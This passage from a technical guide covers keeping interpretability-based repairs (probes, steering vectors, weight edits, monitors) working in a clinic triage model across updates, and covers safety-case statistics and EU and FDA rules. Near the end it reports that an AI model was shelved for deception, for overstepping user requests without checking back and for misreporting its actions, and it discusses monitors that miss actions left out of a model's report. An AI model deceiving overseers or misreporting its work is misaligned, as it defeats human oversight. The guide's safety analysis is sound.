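| Users and topics | The policy may not cover new cases | The threshold may not suit the new text | May act on messages nobody tested | May miss a new name for the drug |
| Prompt, documents and tools | Has different text to judge | Activations shift | May push too far alongside a new instruction | Old text in the prompt can bring back the old answer |
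| Precision and serving software | Little effect | Little effect on prompts, more on generated text | The direction survives, but the model may get worse | Rounding can remove small changes |
| Added adapter or other fine-tuning | Still works, but replies may differ | Ranking or threshold may fail | Strength needs retesting | Can fade |
| New version from the supplier | Still works, but replies may differ | Needs retesting and often refitting | Needs retesting and often rebuilding | The new weights don't contain it |

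### New topics and new prompts

A probe can fail even if the model stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in another collection, whose scores were lower overall. The clinic could see a similar drop if a new app led patients to write shorter messages.

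Changing the prompt also changes the activations. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 out of 1 with the prompt it was trained on, but 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt. Padding of the same length also made the probe worse, so even adding a harmless paragraph to the system prompt is a reason to retest.

A weight edit can fail when the prompt contains the old information. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes an edit to Llama 3 8B that changed its answer about who the US president is. The model gave the new answer when completing a plain statement, but returned to its original answer when the prompt first asked whether Joe Biden was president. At the clinic, an old guideline in the document store or a patient who mentions "the usual 90 mg" might have the same effect. The test cases for an edited dose should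 therefore include prompts that mention the old one.

### Lower precision and new serving software

Operators often quantise a model to save memory, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This slightly alters the activations, but probes usually still work. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them unchanged to updated copies of the same models. In 840 tests on quantised copies, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of them and never fell below 0.70.

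Serving software can also change a probe's verdicts, mainly by changing the text the model writes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changing batch sizes and numerical formats reversed 0.076% of verdicts at the end of the prompt and 2.8% at the 20th generated token. Tiny rounding differences sometimes changed which token the model generated, and the text then diverged from the original run. Where the texts had diverged by the 20th token, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

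Overall accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points at that token because new errors and new correct verdicts nearly cancelled out. The clinic should therefore check a new server by comparing verdicts message by message. It should also look for invalid numbers. Gemma 3 4B's activations exceeded the largest value that one 16-bit format can hold, so a probe could not read the later layers.

Steering directions also change little under quantisation. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built vectors separately for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of four models. The 8-bit vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit vectors 0.945 to 0.990. But quantisation sometimes made the models themselves less capable. Before any steering, the 4-bit format cut Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5%.

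Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, transferred steering from one precision to another, which Bhandari and Wade did not do. The method was more elaborate than theirs and varied the steering from token to token. On 4-bit copies of two small models, steering fitted at full precision did not leave significantly more toxic text than steering refitted on the copies.

Weight edits are more exposed, because quantisation rounds the same numbers that the edit changes. If the weights span a range *R* and each gets *b* bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

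*q* = *R* / (2^*b* − 1).

If weights span a range of 0.3, the gap between adjacent quantized values is about 0.0012 at 8 bits and 0.02 at 4 bits. An edit that changes a weight by 0.005 therefore moves it about four steps at 8 bits. At 4 bits, rounding usually erases the edit, unless the weight was already close to the point where it would round to the next value.

*CACHE-UK* (2026) calls this a "resolution barrier". At 4 bits, the existing editing methods it tested worked almost perfectly on the original wording but on only 12% to 22% of paraphrases. Edits often generalise poorly at full precision too, so quantisation may not cause all of that gap. Other changes survive quantisation better. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which suppresses knowledge with trained gates instead of a rank-one edit, lost only a little of its effect after quantisation.

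A quantised model can also seem fine while its behaviour has changed. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) tracked a preference that a model had picked up in training. At 8 bits nothing changed. At 4 bits the model stayed fluent but its preference shifted, and at 3 bits even the original model's answers got worse. The clinic should therefore run its test kit on the copy that patients will use.

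### Fine-tuning after an edit

If the clinic corrects the drug's maximum dose with a weight edit and another department then fine-tunes the edited model to write discharge letters, the correction can disappear, even if none of the new training examples mentions the drug. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, trains an adapter made of pairs of small matrices and adds each pair's product to the existing weights.

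*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits on a set of factual questions.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
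| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Averaged over these models and 100 to 10,000 edits, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate by 38% of its earlier value, compared with 29% to 30% for LoRA and its variant DoRA. The reduction from full fine-tuning varied widely between models, from under 5% in GPT-J to 74% in Llama 2, so a clinic can't assume from these averages that LoRA is the safer choice for its own model.

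AlphaEdit generally lost more than MEMIT after fine-tuning. With 100 edits to Llama 2, AlphaEdit fell 35 percentage points after LoRA fine-tuning, while MEMIT fell 10. With 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT shrank from 42 points to 4. MEND, which trains a separate network to produce the edits, fell from 82% to 63% in Llama 3.1 after DoRA fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it stores edits in directions that ordinary keys hardly use. Fine-tuning could overwrite those directions without making the model worse on its training examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one test on Llama 2, the researchers fine-tuned only the layers that AlphaEdit hadn't edited, and the success rate of 1,000 edits still fell from 100% to 60%. The edited weights hadn't changed, so the damage must have come from the layers around them. Changes in earlier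 layers can alter the key that a drug's name produces, and changes in later layers can alter what the model does with the resulting value.

The paper also reports that fine-tuning all the layers did less damage than fine-tuning only some of them. But its success rates for fine-tuning all layers, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to those it gives elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, so the comparison may mix two models.

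Edited facts also fade faster than facts learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and then trained it on four tasks, leaving out any examples related to the edits. The model kept about 80% of a sample of pretrained facts after every task, but usually a smaller share of the edited ones. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT lasted least well after training on web text, film reviews and instructions. ROME edits lasted best after the fourth task, which used training examples in the same short factual format as the edits.

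A likely reason is that pretraining presents a fact in many contexts and spreads it over many layers, whereas an edit makes one small change in a few layers. Measurements by Cheng and colleagues fit this explanation. Fine-tuning changed the model's activations more than editing did, and in more layers. The edits that fine-tuning erased had changed the activations less than the edits that survived. The new answers in surviving edits also tended to be common words, such as "English" or "piano".

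When an edit is erased, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". If an edit to a dose faded, the model could likewise give a third number, so checking that 90 mg hasn't returned isn't enough.

Wen and Zhang found that edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones when they trained only the last 8 of the model's 48 layers. But the other department may need to train more layers. It is simpler to keep a copy of the unedited weights, fine-tune that copy, and then recalculate the edit for it.

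### Steering vectors on later versions

The honesty vector built for Llama 3.3 70B still worked after further training made the model misbehave, and it also worked on models trained to conceal a behaviour. Its creators put the chance that such vectors survive realistic fine-tuning at about 60%. Their doubt is reasonable, because the training in both tests may have changed the models little compared with a supplier's full round of training. They gave only about a 40% chance that the steering would work if left on permanently, without choosing the layer and threshold again for each deployment.

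Other vectors lose much of their effect when moved. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and exchanged them between versions of the same model. Vectors from instruction-tuned or mathematics versions gave the base models 28% to 74% of the gain that the base models' own vectors gave. A partial gain like this might make a repair look as if it still worked, so the clinic has to measure the correction rate again.

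Steering may also become harder if the model is replaced with a larger one. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 essay, argues that the range of useful steering strengths narrows as models grow. Below that range the model recovers from the steering, and above it the text becomes incoherent. The author tried to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes say that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, while larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The author tried two more questions on the three smaller models and found the same pattern.

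This evidence is thin because each vector came from a single pair of words, five short programming questions were the only measure of lost ability, and, as the author accepts, forcing a model to state a known falsehood may be unusually hard. In the comments, another researcher who used a different method reported no clear limit in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

Still, larger models show other signs of resistance. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that the same steering method had less effect on larger Llama 2 models. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It did so in only 3.8% of cases, and smaller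 models did so less often. The honesty results also come from Llama 3.3 70B, so this resistance evidently didn't prevent useful steering.

A more immediate difficulty is that steering strengths don't carry over between models. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of replies, Mistral worked normally at strengths from −4 to 4, Qwen from −40 to 40 and Gemma from −200 to 200. These differences partly match the typical magnitude of each model's activations. Beyond these ranges, the models soon began to produce endless text or none at all. A clinic that changes models therefore needs a new strength curve, even if the steering direction still works.

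### Probes on later versions

Fine-tuning damages probes much more than quantisation does. In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of cases after LoRA and in 54% after QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a 4-bit model. AUROC fell below 0.70 in about 14% of cases with either method.

The damage depended strongly on the task. Across all updates, including quantisation, such drops affected 57% of probes for personal information but only 8% of probes separating safe XSTest prompts from unsafe ones. This helps explain why Tsatsos found almost no loss with XSTest when probes trained on four base models were used on later versions of those models. Their AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

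This happened even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weights, so movement perpendicular to them has no effect. Measuring the angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

Training that changes what a probe is meant to detect can be especially damaging to the probe. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents and then used older probes to distinguish real things from fictional ones. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3-14B, but only to 0.82 in Llama 3.3 70B.

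A serious failure can occur even when AUROC is stable, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose scores for sound messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the scores of both sound and faulty messages by 1.3, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags 15% of sound messages.

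In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured a jump of this size in practice. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and ran 18 tests on 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of these eleven tests.

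The clinic can reset the threshold without new labels by running its stored non-emergency messages through the updated model. With 5,000 messages and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the new threshold goes just below the 50th highest score. In the nine tests of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection, so the clinic also has to run the known emergencies through the model to check whether any are missed.

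If the ranking has deteriorated, the clinic can try realigning the activations before retraining the probe. It runs the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model and fits a mapping between the two sets of activations, so that the old probe can work on the new model. Duan found that this repaired all 111 damaged probes in one set of tests, counting a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that realigned probes often still had the wrong false-alarm rate at the old threshold, so the clinic should reset the threshold afterwards.

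Switching to another supplier's model is a bigger change than updating to a new version from the same supplier. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested whether unlabelled text is enough to move probes between different families of models. The simplest probes, based on the difference between two averages, transferred best.

### Monitors and ageing policies

A monitor reads text, so it can keep running when the model's weights change. The clinic could replace Qwen with another company's model and use the same monitor on the first day. A monitor is therefore a useful backup while the team rebuilds a probe or a steering vector.

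The clinic should still retest the monitor, because a classifier trained on the old model's wording might flag good replies from the new one. A monitor built on a rented language model is also subject to a second supplier's updates and shutdown dates.

A policy can become outdated even if all the software stays the same, for example when a hospital lowers a dose limit, a new medicine becomes common, or the clinic lets the model book appointments. The monitor will keep applying the old policy, and its test scores won't fall if the test cases also predate the change. Someone at the clinic needs to review the policy whenever clinical guidance or the model's permitted actions change.

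### A maintenance procedure

The clinic can manage these risks with a routine that one named person is responsible for.

1. **Pin the version.** Record the exact weights, adapters, numerical precision, serving software, system prompt, tools and document collection. Turn off automatic updates. With a rented model, request a dated version if the provider offers one. Any difference from this record is a reason to retest.

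2. **Store the test cases and their results.** Keep the test kit and several thousand sound messages, with the original replies and probe scores, and compare new results case by case.

3. **Track the alarm rate.** In the earlier example, the probe flagged about 54 of the clinic's 60 daily hazards and 56 of its 940 other messages, or 110 in total. Chance alone would usually keep the daily number between about 90 and 130. When it moves outside that range, run the stored messages again. If their scores have changed, the cause is in the model or its software. If not, the incoming messages have probably changed.

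4. **Set the retest triggers.** Besides any change to the pinned setup, these should include an unusual alarm rate, a reported incident and new clinical guidance. A new server may need only a comparison of replies and scores. After fine-tuning, the team should check the edits, reset the probe's threshold and measure a new strength curve. With a new model version, it should first run the test kit without the repair, because the fault may have gone.

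5. **Give the repair an expiry date.** Three months is a reasonable first choice for a clinic whose messages and guidelines change often. The date should also fall well before the provider shuts down the pinned version. When it arrives, the team runs the kit with and without the repair, adds recent cases, and renews the repair only if it still helps.

6. **Practise removing it.** In a test environment, undo the repair and check that the stored cases give the unrepaired results again. Subtracting an edit from a copy that someone has since quantised or fine-tuned won't necessarily restore the original behaviour. The plan also needs a temporary safeguard, such as sending all messages about swallowed medicines to a nurse.

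Tracking the number of alarms can't replace the stored cases. If the probe's detection rate fell from 90% to 45% while its false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 9%, it would flag about 27 hazards and 85 other messages a day. The total of 112 would be almost the same as before, but the probe would miss 33 hazards a day instead of 6.

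## Judging a repair for safety-critical use

A repair can pass every retest and still be too unreliable for its intended use. With the probe and the clinician in place, about 6 of the clinic's 60 daily hazards would still not get the right response. Good maintenance only keeps that number from rising. Someone has to decide whether patients should rely on such a system at all.

### Safety-critical uses and temporary measures

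A use is safety-critical if a wrong output can lead to death or serious injury before anyone is likely to correct it. The same model can be in safety-critical use when it answers a parent whose child has swallowed tablets, but not when it answers a question about parking. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI similarly considers how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output matters. A model that drafts replies for a nurse to check acts less independently than one that writes directly to parents, though its mistakes could be just as dangerous.

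A temporary measure limits harm while someone works on a remedy. A permanent remedy either removes the cause or has enough evidence behind it to stay in place. For a frozen model, removing the cause usually means replacing the model or taking the decision away from it. The same technique can be temporary or permanent. For example, a clinic could have a nurse read every message about swallowed medicine for a month or indefinitely. Temporary measures tend to become permanent when nobody is looking for a remedy, so the team should name the person responsible for finding one.

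### The argument a reviewer should demand

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A reviewer should ask for a safety case before a repair goes live.

| Part of the argument | The clinic's version | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient describes an emergency and isn't told to get urgent help | Describing a technical fault, such as a low probe score, instead of the harm |
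| Tolerable failure rate | At most 1 such case in 10,000 messages | Choosing the rate after seeing the results |
| Evidence | Results for the whole system, including the clinician, on new cases | Quoting the probe's AUROC |
| Remaining risk | Emergencies the probe misses; untested languages; slow reviews at night | Writing "none known" |
| Safe fallback | The clinicians' fixed answer and a nurse's telephone line | Running the fallback on the same server as the model |

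Clinicians can judge a tolerable miss rate more easily if the team converts it into cases. At 1,000 messages a day, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows one missed emergency every ten days, or about 37 a year. The probe and the clinician together miss 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times the limit.

The argument also has to include the harm that the repair adds. The clinician's three hours of reading each day leave less time for other patients. The team needs to test the fallback separately by disconnecting the model and measuring how long a message takes to reach a nurse.

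### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the repaired system fails with probability *p* on each message. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 100. Supporting a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests.

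Each failure raises the number of tests needed.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |

The team has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it discards each run that contains a failure and starts again until a run has no failures, the bound no longer holds.

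A system that only just meets the target will nearly always fail this test. One that fails once in 20,000 messages, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 test messages without a failure. At one failure in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The same arithmetic applies to any result of zero. In the clinical trial, the sparse autoencoder corrected none of the 79 missed hazards, but Basu and colleagues give a 95% interval with an upper limit of 4.6%, so the method might still correct as many as one in 22. (The rule above gives 3.8%. Their limit is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.)

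The clinic can reach its target with fewer cases if it tests only on emergencies. About 6% of its messages describe one, so 1 missed emergency in 10,000 messages is 1 in 600 emergencies. Showing that the probe meets this target takes 1,800 tests without a miss. The work doesn't shrink as much as the number of cases, because someone has to find 1,800 real emergencies without using the probe, which would leave out exactly the cases it misses. That means reading about 30,000 messages, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes each.

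Rewording the same incidents is cheaper but adds much less evidence. Suppose the clinic writes 20 versions of each of 1,500 incidents, for 30,000 tests in total. If the system fails on one version, it will probably fail on others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of versions per incident and *r* is the correlation between their results. With *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5 and the 30,000 tests are worth about 2,860. A clean run would then support a failure rate of only about 1 in 950. The clinic can't estimate *r* from a run without failures, but it can get a rough idea from the unrepaired model's mistakes.

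The bound also applies only to messages like those tested. Thirty thousand messages from one winter include many about flu but few about heatstroke, and no formula corrects for the shortage of heatstroke cases.

### Safeguards that miss the same cases

Because one safeguard rarely reaches such a low rate, teams combine several. The chance that two safeguards both miss an emergency is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

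Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of emergencies. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first misses, so together they miss 1% of all emergencies. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 5%.

If two safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 emergencies, and 50 of those are the same ones, together they miss 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The second safeguard performs much better on the emergencies that the first already catches, missing only 50 of those 900. Three safeguards with the same 10% miss rate and independent errors would together miss 0.1%. If the third instead misses half of what gets past the first two, the total is 2.5%.

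Safeguards tend to miss the same cases when they depend on the same thing. A probe and a steering vector both depend on the model's activations, so an unusual phrase that makes one miss an emergency may make the other miss it too. A clinician who sees the model's reassuring reply first may agree with it. One server failure can disable every safeguard on that server. A fixed rule that sends any message containing "swallowed" to a nurse is crude, but its mistakes have little to do with the model's activations.

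To measure the overlap, the team has to check how many of the first safeguard's misses the second one catches, and there may be few misses to check. If the first safeguard missed 15 emergencies in testing and the second caught all 15, the second could still miss up to 18% of such cases, so the pair could miss up to 1.8% of all emergencies.

### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) puts most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system (or has it developed) and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. The deployer, who uses the system in their work, has fewer duties. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which under Annex III include systems for emergency patient triage.

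Those rules don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying them are now in force. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The second date applies to high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act as adopted in 2024 included medical devices among these products, and the EU's separate medical device rules already apply.

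Once the duties apply, Article 15 will require a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. The provider will also have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Backup and fail-safe plans can count towards robustness. A repair that changes the number of missed emergencies would make the stated accuracy figures wrong, so the provider would have to measure accuracy again.

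Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to spot "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", disregard or override an output, and stop the system. A clinician who overrides a bad reply exercises oversight without correcting anything inside the model. Basu and colleagues therefore read too much into Article 14 when they argue that rules like it assume that understanding a model's internals makes it possible to correct its errors.

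If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately make the system comply, or withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system endangers health must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that finds its system has missed emergencies therefore can't just add a steering vector without telling them.

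The repair may also change who is responsible. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider's original assessment didn't plan for and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition depends on what a change does rather than how someone makes it, so one sentence in a system prompt could qualify. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it:

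- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that bought an approved triage system and then steered its activations could fall under the second rule. It would then need its own documentation, risk management and conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The original provider would generally have to give the hospital information and technical access. A clinic that set up a general-purpose model for triage has probably been a provider from the start.

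Systems on the market before the new dates get a grace period under Article 111, but a significant change to the design ends it. A clinic with an older system should therefore get legal advice before making an extensive repair.

### What the FDA expects

In the United States, the first step is to determine whether the software is a medical device. In *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on mental health software, Guerrieri (2025) contrasts an app that offers daily motivational tips, which isn't a device, with one that provides computerised therapy for psychiatric disorders, which the FDA regulates.

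Whether a repair to a medical device legally requires a new FDA submission depends on how the FDA authorised the device. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. For these, a major change in intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, requires a new submission. For high-risk devices that needed full premarket approval, any change affecting safety or effectiveness requires one, with some exceptions. These rules apply even if the manufacturer calls the repair temporary. If a change needs no submission, the manufacturer still has to document it in its quality system.

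The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a change plan authorised in advance contain a small number of specific modifications, each linked to a test with acceptance criteria set beforehand. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the system and generally come from several sites. The modifications must stay within the device's intended use.

By that standard, it looks specific enough to propose resetting a probe's threshold after each software update and accepting the new threshold only if it catches a stated share of known emergencies. A plan to fix future faults with whatever steering vector works looks too vague. If a planned change misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer can't install it under the plan and will probably need a new submission. Departing from the plan can make selling the device illegal. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*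 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that, under the August 2025 version, manufacturers still need to check when a change requires a new submission.

These recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA wrote many of them with retrained models in mind. Guerrieri lists open questions for generative AI, including how specific a plan can be and whom the manufacturer must notify when a device doesn't work as intended. A separate 2025 draft recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release, because changes in input data can create risks that are hard to notice. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It has made AI guidance a priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

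The August 2026 discussion paper may eventually lead to clearer rules. It drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. For now, a manufacturer planning an internal repair should consult the FDA's reviewers before starting, as the agency encourages.

### Whether an unexplained repair can support a safety claim

The case for layered repairs is that switching the model off could harm more patients. Suppose patients would have to phone the clinic instead, and 10 of the 60 with an emergency each day would give up or wait too long. The unrepaired model misses 33 of the 60. With the probe and the clinician, the clinic misses 6, so withdrawing the repaired service would leave four more patients a day without timely help. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warns that badly calibrated regulation could delay patients' access to useful tools. Its members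 include device makers and AI developers, who would profit from that access, but such delays would still harm patients.

Medicine accepts treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed that it worked, while researchers were still arguing about how. By this reasoning, a steering vector that performs well in a good trial doesn't need an explanation of how it works.

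The opposing view is that a drug trial supports a claim about future patients because human bodies change slowly, whereas a model's inputs and software can change overnight. If nobody knows why a vector works, nobody can predict which change will stop it working, so the tests show little beyond how it performed in the past. Basu and colleagues' results add to the doubt, since a probe that separated hazards almost perfectly gave no reliable way to correct the replies.

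An explanation isn't a guarantee either. Basu and colleagues cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who argued in 2021 that current methods of explaining medical AI offer "false hope" because the explanations don't reliably show when a model is wrong, and who recommended rigorous validation instead. Research on weight editing gives their argument some support. Causal tracing provided a convincing account of where a model stores a fact, but it didn't predict which layer to edit.

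Much of the disagreement about unexplained repairs disappears once the claim is precise. An unexplained repair can justify the claim that, on this version of the model and these kinds of messages, the clinic missed 6 emergencies in 1,000 messages instead of 33, but not the claim that the model is safe for triage. The first claim may be enough to keep a service running for three months while a clinician reads the flagged messages. A claim with no time limit requires either an explanation that lets people predict where the repair will fail or a safeguard that still works when the repair fails.

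The choice between keeping the service and withdrawing it also depends on a detection rate that the clinic hasn't yet measured on its own messages. At the more pessimistic rate from the earlier example, the probe and the clinician would miss 11 emergencies a day rather than 6, which is worse than the telephone line's 10.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was scrapping the release because internal tests had raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond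 what users asked without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done.

Both faults are hard to repair from outside the model. A monitor that relies on the model's report will miss any action the report leaves out, so a monitor has to check the actions themselves before the software carries them out.

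Withholding the model was also easier than withdrawing a live service. No customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, people could keep using OpenAI's existing models, and the company could continue training. A clinic that switches off its triage service still has patients waiting and can't train a replacement model. The case is a good precedent for refusing to launch a model that fails its tests, but it doesn't establish when to switch off one that people already use. It also shows the value of finishing the safety argument before launch, when a negative answer is least disruptive.

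### Withdraw, restrict, repair temporarily or accept

How much evidence is needed depends on the decision. One credible report of serious harm can justify withdrawing a service for a day, while permanently accepting a repair can require tens of thousands of tests.

| Decision | When to choose it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | The alternative does less harm than the best repaired version, or nobody can tell which replies are faulty | A credible case of serious harm; a check that the alternative can handle the extra patients |
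| Restrict | The fault affects a type of request that software can recognise without the model | The share of those requests that the software misses; enough staff to answer the rest |
| Repair temporarily | The repaired service does less harm than withdrawal, even on a pessimistic estimate | A trial of the whole system on real cases; its disruption rate; a tested fallback; an end date |
| Accept | The upper bound on the failure rate is below the tolerable rate | Enough independent, representative tests; safeguards tested together; legal review; agreed retest triggers |

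The team can work through the decisions in this order:

1. **Switch to the fallback.** When a serious report arrives, send the affected messages to a nurse. If nobody can say which messages are affected, send all of them.
2. **Look for a restriction.** If a simple rule catches nearly all the affected messages, the model can go back to answering the others.
3. **Compare the repair with withdrawal.** Measure how many emergencies each would miss, and use the upper bound for the repair. If the repair still comes out ahead, install it with an end date. If not, keep the service off.
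4. **Compare the repair with the tolerable rate.** Accept it only if the upper bound is below that rate. Otherwise, it stays temporary, and the search for a replacement continues.

At the clinic, the first two steps would send every message about a child swallowing medicine to a nurse. For other emergencies, the third step requires a fairly small trial. If the probe and the clinician missed 10 of 100 real emergencies, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 16.4%, compared with 16.7% for the telephone line. Finding 100 emergencies would mean reading about 1,700 messages, which would take 56 hours. The result would narrowly justify a temporary repair if the telephone line's figure is reliable.

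The fourth step would fail because missing 10% of emergencies is 60 times the tolerable rate, and more testing would only confirm this. The limit may look unreasonable, since neither the repaired model nor the telephone line can meet it, and the clinic might decide to relax it. If so, it should do this openly and write the expected number of missed emergencies next to the new limit, rather than repeatedly renew a three-month repair.
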